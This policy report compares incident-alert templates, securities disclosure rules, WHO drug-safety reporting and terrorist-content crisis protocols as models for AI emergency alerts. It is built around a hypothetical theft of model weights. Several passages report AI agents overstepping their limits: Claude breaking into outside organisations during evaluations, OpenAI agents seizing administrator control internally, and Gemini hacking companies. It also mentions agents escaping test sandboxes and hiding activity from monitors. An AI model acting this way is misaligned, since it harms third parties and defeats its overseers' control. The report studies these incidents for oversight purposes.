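The Commission's template for serious incidents involving the most capable models already applies to AI developers. It asks for nine things, and the first seven belong in the initial report: dates, harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response, and its recommendations to authorities. A root-cause analysis and any patterns from earlier monitoring, including near misses, can come later. The company only has to report what it knows at the time. As act legal points out, the template has no clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a reader who receives two versions might not know which to believe.

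### A ten-field alert

None of these forms was designed to warn a foreign official urgently, but ENISA (2026) has published the fields of a form that comes fairly close. It is for makers of software and connected devices, who report under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The form has 27 fields for a severe incident. Only nine are required in the first 24 hours, including one that is required only if the company has the information.

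A minimum alert could have ten fields. For the Friday break-in, the table shows how the company might have filled them in at 22:15, 15 minutes after confirming the theft.

| Field | Friday, 22:15 UTC | Forms that already ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's name, and a duty officer's number that someone will answer all night | ENISA (name only) |
| Status | First alert, version 1 | ENISA, DORA |
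| What happened | An intruder copied the weights of our newest model | ENISA, Commission template, Illinois |
| AI system | Name and version; can break into well-defended networks | ENISA and Commission template (not its abilities) |
| Times | Break-in found at 18:00, theft confirmed at 22:00 | ENISA, Commission template; Illinois (date only) |
| Cause | Deliberate, by unknown people | ENISA |
| Places | Services down in California, Germany and China; file sent to a server in Malaysia | ENISA (EU countries only) |
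| Certainty | Theft confirmed; server's location probable; loss of personal data unknown | ENISA (from 72 hours) |
| Action needed | Disconnect the server at the attached address and keep its disks | Commission template; ENISA (optional) |
| Who may see this | GREEN: partners in government and critical infrastructure, nothing public | ENISA (optional) |

The company could take most of this information from its existing paperwork. The "Action needed" field matters most to the Malaysian authorities, but its nearest equivalent in ENISA's form is advice to a product's users, which is optional on the first day. The Commission's template includes recommendations, but only to EU authorities. None of these forms has a specific field for what a model can do, although a government would respond very differently to the theft of a model that writes advertising copy than to the theft of a more dangerous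 one.

The alert includes "cause" to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. ENISA lets companies answer "unknown" when asked whether they suspect malice, and the alert should also allow that answer, because a confident wrong answer could be worse than no answer.

The alert leaves out the root cause, the number of people affected and any guess about who the thieves are. The engineers could supply those later, and an early guess about the thieves could do a lot of damage. Each update would carry a new version number and replace the previous one. If the company opened every legal report with the latest version, the reports to BaFin and California would at least start from the same facts. The lawyers would still need to check whether the address or the description of the model could legally leave the country.

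By sending the alert at 22:15, the company creates a dated record that it knew about the theft, which makes it hard to argue later that a reporting clock started on Saturday. A cautious lawyer might therefore hold the alert back. Regulators could remove much of this problem by accepting the alert as the first notice under their own rules and letting the fuller report follow on the normal schedule. NIS2's 24-hour early warning already works roughly this way, and the AI Office could probably do the same without new legislation, since it already accepts incomplete initial reports. California would gain the most, because it would learn of the injury on Sunday instead of waiting up to fifteen days for the full report.

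## Handling stock-market disclosure

If the company in the Friday break-in is listed on a stock exchange, it also has to decide when to tell investors. Anyone who buys its shares on Monday morning will assume that nobody else has its newest model, while officials in several countries already know it was stolen. Securities law is meant to prevent such unfairness, so it pushes the company to disclose the theft. But if the company does so while the police are still looking for the copies, the thieves will learn that it has noticed.

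### Item 1.05 of Form 8-K

US-listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has covered cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is *material*.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Even an accidental leak can count. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a listed bank may have to report a break-in at its cloud provider.

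An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Lost customers and a damaged reputation count, as do repair bills. According to a memo on JD Supra, the SEC singled out theft of a company's "crown jewels" as a case where the company may know enough to decide that an incident is material before it has all the facts. The weights of a developer's newest model would almost certainly qualify as crown jewels.

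The four days run from the company's decision, not from the discovery, as the consulting firm Protiviti stresses. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", and it can't then hold back the filing because an investigation is still running. Even so, *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from an SEC data vendor, notes that the discovery, the decision and the filing can be days or weeks apart.

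The filing can be short. It covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It doesn't have to say whether the company has fixed the problem, according to another memo on JD Supra, and the company can leave out technical details whose disclosure would hinder its response. Foreign companies listed in the United States use Form 6-K instead and generally report only what they have already disclosed elsewhere.

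### Delays and attempts at repeal

A company can publish later if the US Attorney General decides that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases by 60 more. Companies apply through the FBI, and if no answer has come by the fourth business day, they have to file.

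Nobody appears to publish a count of the delays granted. The data vendor's guide calls them rare, and two are well documented:

- **AT&T** learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. It told the public on 12 July, 84 days later, as Friedman (2024), in *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident*, reported. The incident affected nearly all of its customers.
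- **F5**, which makes network equipment, learned on 9 August 2025 that state-backed hackers had broken in. They had taken source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. It published on 15 October, 67 days later.

F5's case is the closer precedent for stolen weights, because the thieves had taken something that would help them attack other organisations. F5 used the delay before disclosure to prepare fixes, which it released when it disclosed the theft. A developer would gain less from a delay because it can't patch a stolen model, although the police could use the time to find the copies.

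An alerting body has no right to request a delay. If the Malaysian police needed another week before disclosure, they would have to persuade the US government to act for them. The rule doesn't limit "public safety" to Americans, but the Justice Department would presumably consider Americans' safety first.

In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the item, arguing that early publicity hampers confidential work with the police and gives extortionists leverage. They had some evidence for the second point. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software firm MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack.

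In May 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect (Cooley, *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). It has since proposed that companies disclose less about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). But as of early December, it does not appear to have proposed repealing or amending Item 1.05.

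### When a company's own model does the damage

Item 1.05 fits a stolen model much better than an escaped agent, because the incident has to endanger the company's *own* systems or information.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet from within an outside firm's test environment, or while interacting with one. Anthropic wasn't a listed company then, but even if it had been, the item probably wouldn't have applied, because the systems in danger belonged to other people. A listed victim would have had to consider filing.

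OpenAI's agents did more damage inside OpenAI itself. Before they reached Hugging Face, they had taken administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's internal services. At a listed company, that would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, and the company would have to decide whether it was material. Whether investors hear about an attack on an outside organization could therefore depend on what damage the agents did to the developer's own systems first.

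Google has come closest to a real test, because its parent company, Alphabet, is listed. Google's silence of nearly two months about the companies Gemini hacked may have been lawful, since the systems weren't Alphabet's and three hacks could easily be immaterial to a company that large.

Other disclosure duties may fill part of this gap. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic is listed, requires prompt disclosure of material information of any kind, though a company can sometimes wait if it can keep the matter confidential. Annual and quarterly reports must cover known threats to the business. A company can also use another item of Form 8-K to announce anything it thinks investors should know. It mustn't mislead investors, who may have grounds to sue if it warns that its models *could* attack outsiders when they already have. But none of these duties sets a fixed deadline of a few days for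 reporting that a company's agent has hacked someone else.

### Anthropic's listing

Until recently these rules mattered more for cloud providers than for developers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had been listed for years while the best-known specialist developers were private. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed its Form S-1 registration statement on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

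Anthropic's filing is unusually frank about what could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amendment on 2 November added that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the threshold in its own safety policy for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

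These warnings describe what might happen, but not how soon investors would hear about it. The filing's passage on governance may be the most relevant to alerts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. A director who approved a warning to Brazil that hurt the share price could cite that duty to justify the decision.

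A private developer does not have to file a Form 8-K unless it has sold bonds or other securities to the public. If thieves took the same model from a private developer and from Anthropic, only Anthropic's investors would be likely to read about it within a week. A listed cloud provider that unknowingly hosted the stolen copy would probably not file a Form 8-K, because its own systems worked as intended and one bad customer is immaterial to a company the size of Amazon.

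### The European rule

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation is broader than Item 1.05 and, as written, faster. It requires an issuer to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is any precise, unpublished information that would probably move the share price significantly, regardless of whose computers were affected. An escaped agent's hack of a bank could therefore qualify as easily as the theft of a model.

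The company can delay publication on its own authority, however. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests.
2. The information it is holding back doesn't contradict its latest public statements on the subject. Since June 2026 this has replaced an older and vaguer test, that the delay must not mislead the public.
3. It can keep the information confidential.

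The company tells its regulator about the delay only when it publishes. If the news leaks, it has to publish as soon as possible.

A company could soon fail to meet the second condition. If it told customers on Friday evening that a technical fault had caused the outage, it could hardly stay silent once it knew about the break-in. The first condition is also hard to apply to an AI emergency, because it protects the *company's* interests. Those don't obviously include the safety of a hospital in another country, though a company would usually have its own reasons for wanting to recover its model.

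Article 17 covers only companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities in the EU. It covers OVHcloud, a French cloud provider that listed in Paris in 2021, but not a company listed only on Nasdaq. A company listed in both the EU and the US would need to follow both sets of rules, and a delay from the US Attorney General wouldn't excuse it from Article 17.

### Whether an alert is selective disclosure

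A US company can send a confidential alert to an international alerting body, a police force or a cyber agency without breaking Regulation FD, the SEC's "fair disclosure" rule. The rule requires a company to make material unpublished information public only if it gives that information to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who could be expected to trade on it.

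Warning some other recipients is more awkward because they may own or trade the company's shares. Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and own shares in it, so asking them to cut off a thief would mean telling two shareholders about the theft. Singapore has both a cyber agency and a state investment fund, GIC, which backed Anthropic before it listed. A warning to banks through FS-ISAC would reach firms that trade shares. The rule exempts disclosures to anyone who has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, and in June 2024 a senior SEC official confirmed that companies can share details of cyber incidents on that basis. The agreements would need to exist before the emergency. A GREEN label probably wouldn't be enough, since it lets recipients pass the message to their peers.

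Recipients also have to obey insider-trading law. Suppose the official in Brasília reads the alert and bets against the company's shares on Monday. In the United States, this is illegal if the official breaches a duty of trust by trading. A 2012 statute makes that duty explicit for federal employees. A foreign official's duty might depend on the terms of the job or on a promise of confidentiality, so the alerting body would be wise to get such a promise from every focal point. EU law is simpler, because it bars almost anyone who knowingly holds inside information from trading on it.

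A less obvious risk is that people who see an alert will trade shares in other companies. For example, someone who learns that a stolen model can break into banks could bet against bank shares. In 2024 a US jury found a drug-company executive liable for trading in another company on news about his own employer, but that was an unusual case, so a confidentiality promise should cover any company that the alert would obviously affect.

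### A filing in the same week as the alert

Suppose the company in the Friday break-in is listed on Nasdaq. All times are UTC, five hours ahead of New York.

| January 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 8th, 21:00 | Regular trading closes |
| Friday 22:00 | Staff confirm the theft of the weights |
| Friday 22:15 | The company sends its alert |
| Saturday 9th, 16:00 | Executives decide that the theft is material and ask the FBI for a delay |
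| Monday 11th, 14:30 | Regular trading opens |
| Thursday 14th, 22:30 | Form 8-K is due |

The SEC counts only business days, so a decision on Friday night would have led to the same Thursday deadline. Waiting until Tuesday to decide would have moved the deadline to Tuesday the 19th, because Monday the 18th is a public holiday. But a four-day wait would be hard to defend with Friday's alert on record.

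*Alerting first* gives governments just over 64 hours before regular trading opens, and just over six days before the filing is due. No securities rule prevents this. The main drawback is that more people know the secret, and any of them could leak it or trade on it.

The one advantage of *filing first* is that a public filing reaches every country at once, including those with no focal point, which no existing alert channel can do. But the filing wouldn't include the server's address or a request to disconnect it, and the thieves can read it too. Filing first makes sense when containment has already failed and the public needs to protect itself.

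*Seeking delay* is worth trying if the police are close to finding the copies. It doesn't replace the alert, because delaying the filing doesn't warn anyone. The company should still have the filing ready for Thursday.

The case against a long delay is strong. Suppose $5 billion of the company's shares change hands each day, and the price falls by 10% when the news comes out. Buyers from Monday to Thursday would have overpaid by about $2 billion. A 30-day delay would cover another 20 trading days and add roughly $10 billion. Sellers would receive that money, so investors as a group would lose nothing, but the buyers would lose it because the company kept quiet. Prompt publication also makes it harder to hide a failure and lets customers know they should change their passwords. The case is even stronger when alerts go out widely, because officials in a hundred countries are unlikely to keep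 a secret for a month.

For a theft, the best order is probably to alert on Friday, request a delay on Saturday only if the police have a specific use for it, and otherwise file by Thursday. The company could update the alert with the planned publication time. The Malaysian police would then know they had until 22:30 on Thursday to reach the server before the thieves could read about the theft.

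## How drug companies' safety reports reach the World Health Organization

Drug companies have had to report safety problems with their own products for decades, and many of those reports reach the World Health Organization. Most of the ones that do are sent through a public authority, which is called routed reporting.

The system grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In the late 1950s many pregnant women took this sedative for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. Doctors in West Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to the defects in 1961. The German manufacturer withdrew it that November, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September. Companies and officials in both countries had heard about the German findings but waited, so a faster warning would have solved only part of the problem.

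The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968. Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish non-profit foundation, has run the programme for WHO since 1978. The centre's *Safety in numbers* describes the aim as collecting evidence from as many sources as possible, so that a country can learn of harm its own data wouldn't reveal.

Membership grew slowly, reaching 100 countries in October 2010, according to *WHO global drug safety programme admits 100th member* (2010). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre now counts over 180 member countries and regions, probably including associate members, which are still building their national systems. Belize was an associate member from 2020 until it became a full member this year, according to PAHO's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026).

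The members' reports go into a global database, VigiBase. In January 2026 it held 44 million reports from 160 countries, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026).

### From a hospital in Dublin to Uppsala

Suppose a woman in Dublin goes into hospital with liver failure three weeks after starting a new arthritis drug. Her doctor suspects the drug and phones the manufacturer on 2 March. The doctor or the patient could also tell the Irish regulator directly. WHO's *#MedSafetyWeek 2026* (2026) urges people to report through national systems even when they aren't sure a medicine was the cause.

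The manufacturer first checks that it has a valid report, which needs only four things:

- a patient who is identifiably a real person, even if the company knows only an age or a sex
- a reporter the company can identify
- at least one suspected drug
- at least one suspected reaction

The deadline starts once the company has all four pieces of information. The report doesn't need a confirmed diagnosis or proof that the drug was responsible. This case is serious because the patient went into hospital. Death, danger to life, lasting disability or a birth defect would also make it serious. EU law gives companies 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days for any other. The day of the phone call counts as day zero, so this report is due by 17 March. The United States also allows 15 days, for serious reactions that the drug's label doesn't already cover.

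The company sends its report to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which sends one copy to the Irish regulator and another to Uppsala. EudraVigilance forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO in 2025, according to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

EU law requires this forwarding, so no official has to decide whether to share the report about the woman in Dublin with the rest of the world. The report also goes to the authorities where the patient fell ill, even if the manufacturer has its headquarters in New Jersey. If an AI company told only its home government about an emergency, nothing would guarantee that the report reached an international body or the authorities where the harm occurred.

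Outside the EU, forwarding depends more on each country's national centre. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* says members are "asked" to send their reports at least every quarter, preferably more often.

### Why reports from 160 countries fit together

Suppose doctors in Brazil and Malaysia each see one similar case. Each regulator has a single report, which could easily be a coincidence. Uppsala has all three reports, but it can count them together only if its software matches them to the same drug and reaction.

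Three shared standards make this possible. ICH E2B, an electronic format that regulators and drug companies developed together, specifies which field holds each piece of information, such as the patient's age or the date of the reaction. A drug dictionary called WHODrug links brand names to active substances, so that Tylenol and Panadol both count as paracetamol. MedDRA, a medical vocabulary, groups different descriptions of the same reaction, so that a patient's "feeling queasy" and a doctor's "nausea" both count as *nausea*. Its broader categories let an analyst search for all stomach and bowel problems at once.

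Regulators can contribute to the same count of reports without agreeing on whether a drug is dangerous or using the same language. Their reports can also be incomplete. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found that, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 77% of VigiBase reports included the patient's age and only 6% included the patient's weight. Requiring little information brings in more reports, but many have too little detail to be conclusive on their own.

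### Looking for a pattern

Nobody can read 44 million reports, so software looks for drugs and reactions that occur together more often than expected. Uppsala's measure is the *information component*, or IC:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

*O* is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction. *E* is the number expected if the two were unrelated.

Say the database has 40 million reports, of which 10,000 mention the arthritis drug and 20,000 mention liver failure. Liver failure then appears in one report in 2,000. If the drug made no difference, liver failure should also appear in about one in 2,000 of the drug's reports, so *E* is 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5. If 20 reports mention both, the IC is log₂(20.5 / 5.5), or about 1.9. An IC of zero means the pair appears exactly as often as expected, and each extra point means it appears roughly twice as often.

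The added halves keep tiny numbers from producing a misleadingly high IC. Analysts also calculate a 95% range for the IC and usually take notice only when its lower end is above zero.

| Reports found (O) | Reports expected (E) | O ÷ E | IC | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.4 | −2.3 |

The last row has the highest ratio of the three, but it rests on a single report, so the software would ignore it.

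A high IC is a reason for a specialist to read the 20 reports, but it can't show that the drug caused liver failure. The patients may already have had liver disease, or have been taking another drug that harms the liver. A newspaper story about the drug might have prompted doctors to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. The database also doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble, so the IC can't measure how risky it is to take. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects*, analysis often finds no link between the reported side effect and the medicine.

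The software raises far more flags than experts could investigate. Using a related measure, Panajotovikj and Mestres found 1.2 million drug-reaction pairs in VigiBase that occurred together suspiciously often, about 16% of all the pairs they examined. The EMA's staff looked closely at 1,201 possible problems in 2025 and closed about three-quarters as unconvincing. They sent 33 to the agency's safety committee. Including those from national regulators, the committee assessed 60 that year, and for 26 it recommended changing the official information for doctors and patients. Another of the 60 concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, and it led to a formal EU review.

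### Missing, duplicate and late reports

In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Doctors reported serious side effects somewhat more often, but still left most of them unreported. Doctors usually blame a lack of time. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann, a guest on the *Drug Safety Matters* podcast episode "#49 Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice", thinks the real problem is that a report doesn't help the patient being treated, and would rather improve how doctors record side effects in the patient's file.

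The same explanation might apply to OpenAI's on-call staff in June, who had to decide whether to stop a test and had no immediate use for a report to anyone else. Engineers would be more likely to send a warning that software had drafted from their own incident log than to fill out a separate form.

Other cases enter the database twice. The doctor in Dublin might tell both the company and the regulator, or publish the case in a journal that several companies read. Drug companies have also created duplicates by sending back "improved versions" of reports they had downloaded from EudraVigilance, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*. If the 20 reports of liver failure described only ten patients, the IC would fall to the second row of the table and the flag would disappear.

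Estimates of how many reports are duplicates depend on the method. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* excluded 2% of VigiBase reports because the Uppsala Monitoring Centre suspected they were duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres used their own matching rules and removed nearly 7%.

Software that removes duplicate reports can also remove too many. Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala centre, tested the centre's older matching software on the 19,042 reports from one African country and found that it would have removed 5,679 of them. A doctor checked 15 of the matched pairs and found no real duplicates. The software used worldwide data to determine which drugs were rare, so it treated drugs common in that country as rare and matched reports about different patients on the same drug. A new version, which uses each country's own patterns,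 would remove 286. Across the whole database, still only 54% of the pairs of drug reports that the new version matched were true duplicates, up from 41% for the old version.

E2B has a field for a report's earlier identification number, which should help identify copies, but the researchers could link only about 65,000 pairs that way. Any AI alert that passes through several offices would need an incident number that every office keeps.

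Delays are harder to measure, because few studies cover the whole route from company to VigiBase. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) studied 1.6 million reports of serious, unexpected reactions that companies had to send to the US regulator. About 10% missed the 15-day deadline, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late. In the EU in 2025, companies met their deadlines for 80% to 97% of reports, depending on which deadline applied. National authorities have the same deadlines for the reports they collect themselves, and met them for 71% to 86%. Sending a warning through a government can therefore add a second source of delay.

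A report can take three and a half months to reach the WHO's collaborating centre in Uppsala even if everyone meets their deadlines. A company may take 15 days to tell a regulator, which may forward its reports only once a quarter.

### Who can see the reports

Members of the WHO programme can search VigiBase, while the public can look up totals for each medicine on a website. The EU is more open because its public site, which covers 4,525 active substances, also shows individual reports with most of the detail removed. Drug companies get fuller access under a confidentiality agreement, and in 2025 they downloaded 6.4 million reports. Academic researchers also have to sign an undertaking.

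Patient privacy requirements have become stricter. After an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, the EMA published rules on which personal details senders must mask or leave out. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, which the older software used to find duplicates. National centres often know much more about a case than Uppsala does, and Barrett and colleagues note that even a human expert can't recognise some true duplicates using only the anonymised copies.

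Commercial secrecy causes less trouble, mainly because a side-effect report contains few secrets. The drug is already on sale, its active substance is public, and the company doesn't have to say on the form how it makes the drug. The company may dislike the publicity, but its competitors have to report too. An AI company's warning could be much more sensitive, since it might reveal how thieves got past the company's security or what an unreleased model can do.

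### What could work for AI

The four-part test for a valid report would also work well for AI emergencies. It allows a company to report a suspicion with whatever information it has, before working out the cause. The ten-field AI alert requires more information because its recipients have to act the same night.

AI law could also borrow the rule that makers must report suspected harm, including from products not yet on the market. A company that runs a drug trial in the EU must report suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected, even if the drug never goes on sale. It has seven days to do so if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The AI Act arguably does not cover the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage in July, but a similar rule for AI would. Every company selling medicines in the EU must also name a qualified person whom regulators can reach around the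 clock, much like a focal point.

The maker's duty should probably stop at reporting events involving its own products, which it knows about better than anyone. From 2018 to 2025, the EU had companies search EudraVigilance for patterns involving selected substances. They sent 61 separate notifications, and regulators confirmed one. Regulators were searching the same data, so the companies had little to add. The EU has ended the experiment.

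A pooled database would suit near misses best. If test escapes are as common as many researchers think, there may be enough cases to compare. A developer that saw two agents hide their activity from automated monitors might think little of it, but a central office that saw ten such cases from five developers would ask whether they shared a training method. Careful developers find and report more incidents, which could unfairly make them look worse. The information component (IC), the statistic used to screen the WHO's database, would help with this. It compares the share of each kind of incident in a company's reports, so a company that reports more of everything doesn't stand out. But developers would first need common terms, because software can't count "sandbox escape", "unexpected network access" and "agent left test environment" together unless someone has decided whether they mean the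 same thing.

This system would be little help in an emergency. The theft of a very capable model might happen only once, and the IC is designed to discount a single report, so somebody would have to read that report and believe it. There would also be less time to act. The arthritis drug will harm people in the same way next month, whereas stolen weights could be in another country by morning. Drug law doesn't rely on the database for urgent problems either. When a company in the EU finds a safety issue that may need prompt action, it must notify regulators separately within three working days. That deadline would still be too long for AI, but a separate urgent channel makes sense.

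Drug regulators can also do more with a warning. They license each product, so they know who makes it, and they can change its label or take it off the market. Most frontier models have no such licence, and withdrawing one from sale would not stop people from using stolen copies.

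## How technology firms and governments respond together to terrorist content

When an attacker films a massacre and posts the video, companies and governments have hours at most to respond, whereas drug-safety reports can take months to reach Uppsala. Since 2019 they have had three voluntary protocols for this. The technology industry runs one, governments and companies share another, and the third belongs to the EU. Under the industry's protocol, companies warn one another and their joint organisation then tells the affected government directly.

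### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The broadcast got fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it while it was live. The first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) says the company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and someone on the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*.

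DW's *New Zealand's Ardern wants answers from Facebook* reported that Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours, blocking over 1.2 million of them during upload. The remaining 300,000 or so, about a fifth, were removed after they had appeared on the site. These figures exclude copies that Facebook missed and copies on other sites.

Software that blocks copies of a video during upload recognises them by a *hash*, a string of digits that identifies the file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use hashes that change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks a frame to an 8-by-8 grid and records, in 64 ones and zeros, whether each square is brighter than average. Saving the video at lower quality flips few of those digits, so the software still finds a match. Cropping it or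 filming it off a television flips many more, so the altered copy may need its own hash.

A hash is hard to turn back into a video, so companies can exchange hashes without sharing the footage or the details of whoever posted it.

### From first alarm to debrief

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. After Christchurch its members turned their improvised response into a procedure, which GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* and later notices describe. It works roughly like this:

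1. Members, GIFCT's small staff, and contacts in police forces and governments notice an attack that may have an online side. Members start comparing notes immediately, without any formal decision.
2. They check whether the event meets the criteria. Until 2025 the highest level required a real attack, video by the attacker or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and distribution on a member's platform or so widely that this looked inevitable.
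3. GIFCT's Operating Board, on which only member companies sit, decides whether to activate the protocol.
4. Members add hashes of the attacker's material to a shared database. Each member searches its own platform and applies its own rules to whatever it finds.
5. GIFCT tells the government of the affected country and its own advisory committee.
6. GIFCT closes the activation once attempts to upload the material have fallen off. Members can still add hashes afterwards.
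7. Members and outsiders hold a debrief.

Most events do not go beyond the first two steps. By June 2022, members had exchanged information about more than 270 attacks in 41 countries and had used the highest level for three of them, according to GIFCT.

### The Christchurch Call and EU protocols

New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies, two months after the Christchurch attack. Its crisis protocol followed in September 2019. Scoop's *Christchurch Call* described the protocol as "a shared set of expectations of exactly who to contact". A government that has been attacked can use it to reach companies and other governments, and a company can use it to reach governments.

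The EU Crisis Protocol, agreed in October 2019, is for attacks whose online effects one country cannot handle alone. National authorities, companies and Europol assess the event, alert each other through contacts named in advance, and share links and hashes while the material is spreading. They review the response afterwards.

| Protocol | Who can start it | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|
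| GIFCT | Its Operating Board | Shared hashes and updates among companies |
| Christchurch Call | Probably any participating government or company that needs help | Contacts across governments and companies |
| EU | Affected EU governments and Europol | Coordination between police and companies |

One attack can activate all three protocols, but activating one doesn't oblige anyone to activate the others. The links between them are mostly messages and shared participants. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* describes them as an "interlinking communications network", which is fair, though people also have to remember three sets of procedures. GIFCT's *Crisis Response Protocols* (2022) introduced a study, led by New Zealand, of the overlaps and gaps between them.

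In September 2019, companies, police and governments also practised together at Europol's headquarters, working through a six-part scenario using both the GIFCT and EU protocols. That December, they tested the Christchurch Call protocol over two days in Wellington, as Ardern announced in *Shared Crisis Response Protocol* (2019).

GIFCT doesn't always have a government contact it can use. After an attack in Volgograd in August 2024, it alerted the Christchurch Call and asked the United Nations to relay the information to Russia. In June 2022, GIFCT (2022) had alerted the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate about another attack. By December 2025, GIFCT (2025) was reporting that it had alerted the Russian government after an attack near Moscow, with no mention of a relay. The Volgograd case is a small precedent for an international body passing a warning from companies to a state.

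### Halle and Buffalo

GIFCT first fully activated its protocol on 9 October 2019, a few weeks after the Europol exercise. That day, a gunman tried and failed to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby while streaming the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service. About five people watched live, but some 2,200 watched the recording before Twitch removed it, and copies spread on the messaging service Telegram. GIFCT activated the protocol about seven hours after the attack began, and members shared hashes of some three dozen distinct videos.

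On 14 May 2022, another gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and also streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots. GIFCT's activation began about two hours and twenty minutes after the attack started and lasted just under 26 hours. Members added about 870 visually distinct items to the database, roughly 740 images and 130 videos. These totals measure how many variants people made, not how many views they received.

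The Buffalo response was faster on both counts, but the video still spread. A copy on Streamable, a video site outside GIFCT, drew more than three million views before the site removed it, and people posted links to it on Facebook. GIFCT's members could share hashes of videos and images through its database, but not yet web links or PDF copies of the attacker's manifesto. GIFCT admitted both gaps in its debrief and aimed to fill them that summer. In November 2025, members were still commenting on a forthcoming pilot for sharing links, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025).

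### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its three levels with three types of activation, none of which outranks the others. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* defines them:

- A *Perpetrator Content Incident* is for material the attacker made that relates directly to the attack.
- A *Digital Footprint Incident* is for an attacker who left no footage of the attack but was very active online.
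- An *Incident Advisory* is for events where the facts are very unclear or there is no obvious end point.

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 activations in 2025 and 28 in 2026 up to 10 November. The 2026 activations were ten Perpetrator Content Incidents, seven Digital Footprint Incidents and eleven Incident Advisories. The wider criteria probably explain part of the increase, so the increase is poor evidence that attacks have doubled.

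The response to each event varies a great deal:

| Attack | Activation lasted | Distinct items hashed | Government alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | About 870 | United States |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | About 110 | United States |
| Montreal, June 2026 | 34 hours | About 6 | Canada |
| Schongau, Germany, July 2026 | 23 hours | About 4 | Germany |

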